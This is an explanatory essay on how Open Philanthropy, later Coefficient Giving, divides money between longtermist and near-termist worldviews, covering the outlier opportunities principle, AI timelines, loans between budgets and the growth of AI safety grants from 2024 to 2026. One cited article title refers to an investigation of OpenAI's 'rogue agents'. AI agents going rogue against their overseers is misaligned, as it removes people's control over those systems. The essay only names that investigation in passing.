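Karnofsky thought the principle mattered even more between longtermists and near-termists than between people who give moral weight to hens and people who don't. A longtermist funder will tend to pass over even extremely outstanding chances to help people now. Cotra explained in her 2021 interview that diminishing returns don't change this because, on the longtermist worldview, the future might be 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present. On that worldview, a long shot at improving the future will nearly always beat helping people today, and so will saving the money until a chance to improve the future appears. A cheaper rare-disease treatment could have beaten the cage-free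 reforms, but none could be cheap enough to compete with a future ten billion times the size of the present, so near-term grants need a rule like this to protect them.

The argument for longtermists concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky wrote that if Open Philanthropy's views on it were correct, the present was "something of an outlier" in its opportunities to influence the long-term future. Few other philanthropists were taking those opportunities. In EA Global's *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat* (2018), an interview with the philosopher Will MacAskill, he said that the world economy has grown at its current rate for only two or three centuries, or about ten generations. Highly capable AI might make it grow far faster, and new technologies might also cause a global catastrophe. A century earlier, humanity had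 almost no likely way to go extinct. Karnofsky thought we might be in the middle of the most important hundred years in history.

He made this argument in the 2018 post under the heading of fairness agreements, and it requires much more than the outlier principle does. An outlier that lasts for decades could take most of the budget every year, and the other worldviews' loss would no longer be modest.

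Karnofsky thought it reasonably likely that Open Philanthropy would recommend over 50% of all available capital for work aimed at good long-term outcomes, including AI safety, biosecurity and peace between major powers. He had doubts about the population ethics behind longtermism. His intuition was that improving the lives of people who will exist anyway matters far more than making it more likely that a large number of happy people will exist. But he also thought that the most value was at stake under longtermism, and that the same work would satisfy longtermists who count animals and those who don't. It isn't possible to say how much of the 50% came from the outlier argument.

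Some of this work may be justified without longtermism. Karnofsky called it "a distinct possibility" that the near-term benefits to humans could justify some efforts to reduce catastrophic risk. According to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), more than $1 billion given to GiveWell's recommendations had saved over 100,000 lives, or roughly one life per $10,000. To match that, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by about one in 80,000. That reduction sounds small, but nobody can measure whether a grant achieves it, and many near-termists distrust this kind of guess.

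Open Philanthropy had tried a similar calculation for pandemics. In the fireside chat, Karnofsky said that research into faster vaccines and treatments could probably absorb over $10 billion, at a cost of about $245 trillion per extinction prevented. Spending $10 billion would therefore buy about a 1 in 25,000 chance of preventing extinction. The cost is $35,000 per life for the roughly 7 billion people he counted as alive, before counting any deaths prevented in smaller pandemics. Karnofsky put the result in the same ballpark as GiveWell's top charities, though he called the analysis very questionable. If something similar is true of AI, near-termists have their own reasons to fund some AI safety work, and funding it requires no sacrifice under any worldview.

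### Why AI timelines became a budget question

Cotra gave AI risk as an example of an agreement about future surprises. If the risk turned out to be larger or more tractable than Open Philanthropy thought at the time, the longtermist worldview would get more money than it would in a safer world.

Under an agreement like this, forecasts about AI matter for the budget. In 2016, after talking to technical advisers, Karnofsky judged it reasonable to expect a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Cotra said this was an important part of the case for making AI a focus area and giving it so much of senior staff's attention. In 2018 and early 2019, Open Philanthropy was planning a large expansion and wanted to know which worldviews should get most of the new money. Cotra said AI timelines, or estimates of when transformative AI will arrive, felt like the most urgent factual question that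 could affect the budget. She planned a fairly simple evaluation of the advisers' arguments, but it grew into a much longer project.

Under Cotra's agreement, the effect of a shorter AI timeline on the longtermist share of funding is less obvious. If transformative AI is close, the danger is probably larger because society has had less time to prepare, which would raise the share. But research and new organisations take years to produce results, so each grant may achieve less, which would lower it.

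### What if the alarm keeps growing?

In the 2023 debate under Sempere's post, Ngo raised a problem with allowing loans between worldviews' budgets. If concern about AI risk grew every year, the AI-risk budget might keep borrowing from the farm animal budget, with repayment promised for when that concern subsided.

Suppose, for illustration, that each worldview has $100 million a year, and the AI-risk worldview borrows $10 million from animal welfare in the first year, $20 million in the second, and so on. By the tenth year it is borrowing the whole animal welfare budget and owes $550 million. A lender would normally expect alarm about AI to rise in some years and fall in others. Ngo argued that the funder can't assume this, because buckets exist partly to protect animal welfare from the possibility that the AI-risk worldview is completely wrong. If that worldview is badly mistaken, the alarm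 may never fall.

Repayment is doubtful even if the worldview is right. If AI causes a catastrophe, nobody will be left to repay the loan, and if it makes the world vastly richer, the money may no longer be worth much to the lender.

Ngo suggested using the AI-risk worldview to make concrete predictions about what would cause more or less alarm. For example, the funder might agree to raise the AI share by five percentage points if AI systems can do a month of a programmer's work unaided by a certain date, and to cut it by five if they can't. Ngo admitted that the scheme would no longer be simple, because specifying the predictions would take a lot of new intellectual work. The tests used to check the predictions can also become too easy as AI improves. Berger noted in March 2026 that METR, a research group that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete, was struggling to continue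 because AI systems were completing its hardest tasks.

Sempere didn't like the alternative of fixed budgets either. As AI risk looks more serious under the AI-risk worldview, a funder with fixed budgets gives up more and more risk reduction for every extra year of good animal life. Ngo agreed that this was unappealing, but thought every scheme has some unappealing results and that moving closer to pure maximisation brings more of them.

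Even without formal predictions, Coefficient Giving's leaders have informally tracked whose expectations about AI proved accurate. Berger wrote that people who expected powerful AI soon had predicted its progress much more accurately than he had. For several years he had half expected a slowdown that never came. This is a good reason to trust those people more about the speed of AI. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous AI will be or how much grants can reduce the danger, and Cotra's agreement depends on those two questions.

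### The money from 2024 to 2026

Spending on AI safety has grown roughly sixfold in two years. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives totals for technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and starting organisations).

| Year | AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
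| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million so far |

In August 2026, the organisation committed $352 million to the AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025, though some of the money will be paid out over several years. Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, will get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will get $68 million over three. The largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

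AI safety and biosecurity together received about two-fifths, or slightly less, of the more than $1 billion the organisation gave in 2025. That is below the half that Karnofsky forecast for longtermist work, but the two categories may leave out other longtermist grants, and his forecast was for all available capital rather than one year's spending.

Global health funding rose even faster. In October 2023, Coefficient Giving promised GiveWell's recommendations $300 million over three years. In December 2025 it promised $175 million for 2026 alone, and in July 2026 it raised that figure to $1 billion. It called this a one-off surge, though it has since committed another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028. GiveWell's recommendations had been getting an average of $100 million a year, less than a third of what AI safety got in 2025, but in 2026 the two are getting about the same amount.

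### Did the principle move the money?

If the principle explains the growth in AI safety funding, there should be signs of both an outlier opportunity and a sacrifice by another worldview.

Some evidence suggests that AI safety has offered unusually good opportunities. Berger wrote that by early 2025 more capable AI had made safety experiments more tractable, and that progress now depended mainly on funding and talent rather than on finding useful lines of research. The technical safety team responded with a detailed call for proposals, and its giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Under Cotra's agreement, this kind of surprise would bring more funding. The organisation also moves quickly when it likes a project. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute. But it made most of its largest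 catastrophic risk grants ever, those over $20 million, in 2026. The principle is meant for rare opportunities, and large AI safety grants are becoming common.

It is harder to find a cause that received less money as a result. Coefficient Giving said it was also significantly increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare in 2026. Moskovitz described the plan as "surging budgets in 2026 across all categories", according to a commenter in *Eric Dalva's quick takes*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum. Dalva had called the GiveWell increase a bad decision, because he expected higher returns from AI, biosecurity and several other fields. He became much less opposed when another commenter said that the money probably didn't come at the expense of those fields. However, Berger wrote in March that the organisation faced some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews.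 Even when every budget grows, money added to one could have gone to another, though none of the announcements identifies a case where this happened.

The GiveWell increase is a poor example of the principle working in the other direction, to protect near-term charity from longtermists. Coefficient Giving halved its funding bar for global health and wellbeing to spend the extra money, whereas a funder pursuing outliers would be paying for grants far above the usual standard. It said the main reason was that it expected much more money for these programmes in future, from both Good Ventures and other donors. It wanted to fund good opportunities before other donors made them scarcer, and to help charities grow enough to use the later money. It chose GiveWell in particular mostly to bring the two organisations' funding bars into line, which is closer to Sempere's advice than to Karnofsky's principle.

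AI was a secondary reason for the increase. If transformative AI arrives safely, it could make the world so much richer that there is less need for global health charity. A fixed global health budget would then do more good if spent sooner. Shorter AI timelines can therefore raise spending on both malaria nets and AI safety in the same year, without the funder favoring one worldview over the other.

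Greater wealth explains part of the growth. Good Ventures' assets rose by roughly 50% between the end of 2023 and December 2025, far too little to explain a sixfold increase by itself. But the organisation was also planning for money that hadn't arrived. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026) reports an interview in which Berger expected AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares.

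Changes of mind explain some of the rest. The head of the AI and biosecurity work reported shorter timelines, citing rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write code and AI companies' revenue growth. Tuna said in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that AI safety had become urgent to her as evidence of progress accumulated and she came to rely on colleagues closest to the subject. She added that global health felt no less urgent by comparison. Her credence in some factual claims about AI seems to have risen, and she did not mention any change in how she values future generations. The default approach would also send more money to AI safety after such a change, even without the outlier principle.

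These explanations are hard to separate because rapid AI progress drives most of them. It makes AI investors richer, shortens timelines and gives safety researchers new things to study. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that funders such as Moskovitz were heavily exposed to AI investments. If so, a crash in AI shares would reduce the money available and perhaps also concern about AI risk. How the funder divided the remaining money would test its principles better than its choices during a boom.

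Staff time also limits how much any rule about worldviews' shares of funding can matter. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post from inside the organisation, explained that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, partly because creating new organisations takes so much of grantmakers' time. By September, AI giving was on course to nearly triple. Faster approvals and more ambitious grantees seem to have made more difference in those six months than any new division of money between worldviews.

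One recent policy does move value from AI to global health, though not to repay a debt between worldviews. Coefficient Giving will donate any shares it receives from investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. The foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that the purpose is to keep the funder's AI policy work independent of the companies it supports.

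No public grant write-up appears to mention the outlier opportunities principle by name, and neither do the announcements of the AI and GiveWell increases. Its two main public advocates both left before the 2026 surge, Karnofsky in April 2024 and Cotra in 2025. Another rule from the 2018 post, a minimum share for "straightforward charity", has lasted better. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving recalled the idea and noted that GiveWell's recommendations would get a little over 10% of its 2026 giving, close to the minimum Karnofsky had proposed. The lack of public mentions of the outlier principle is only weak evidence that nobody uses it privately, because the organisation now publishes only selected grants, as a commenter in Dalva's discussion pointed out.
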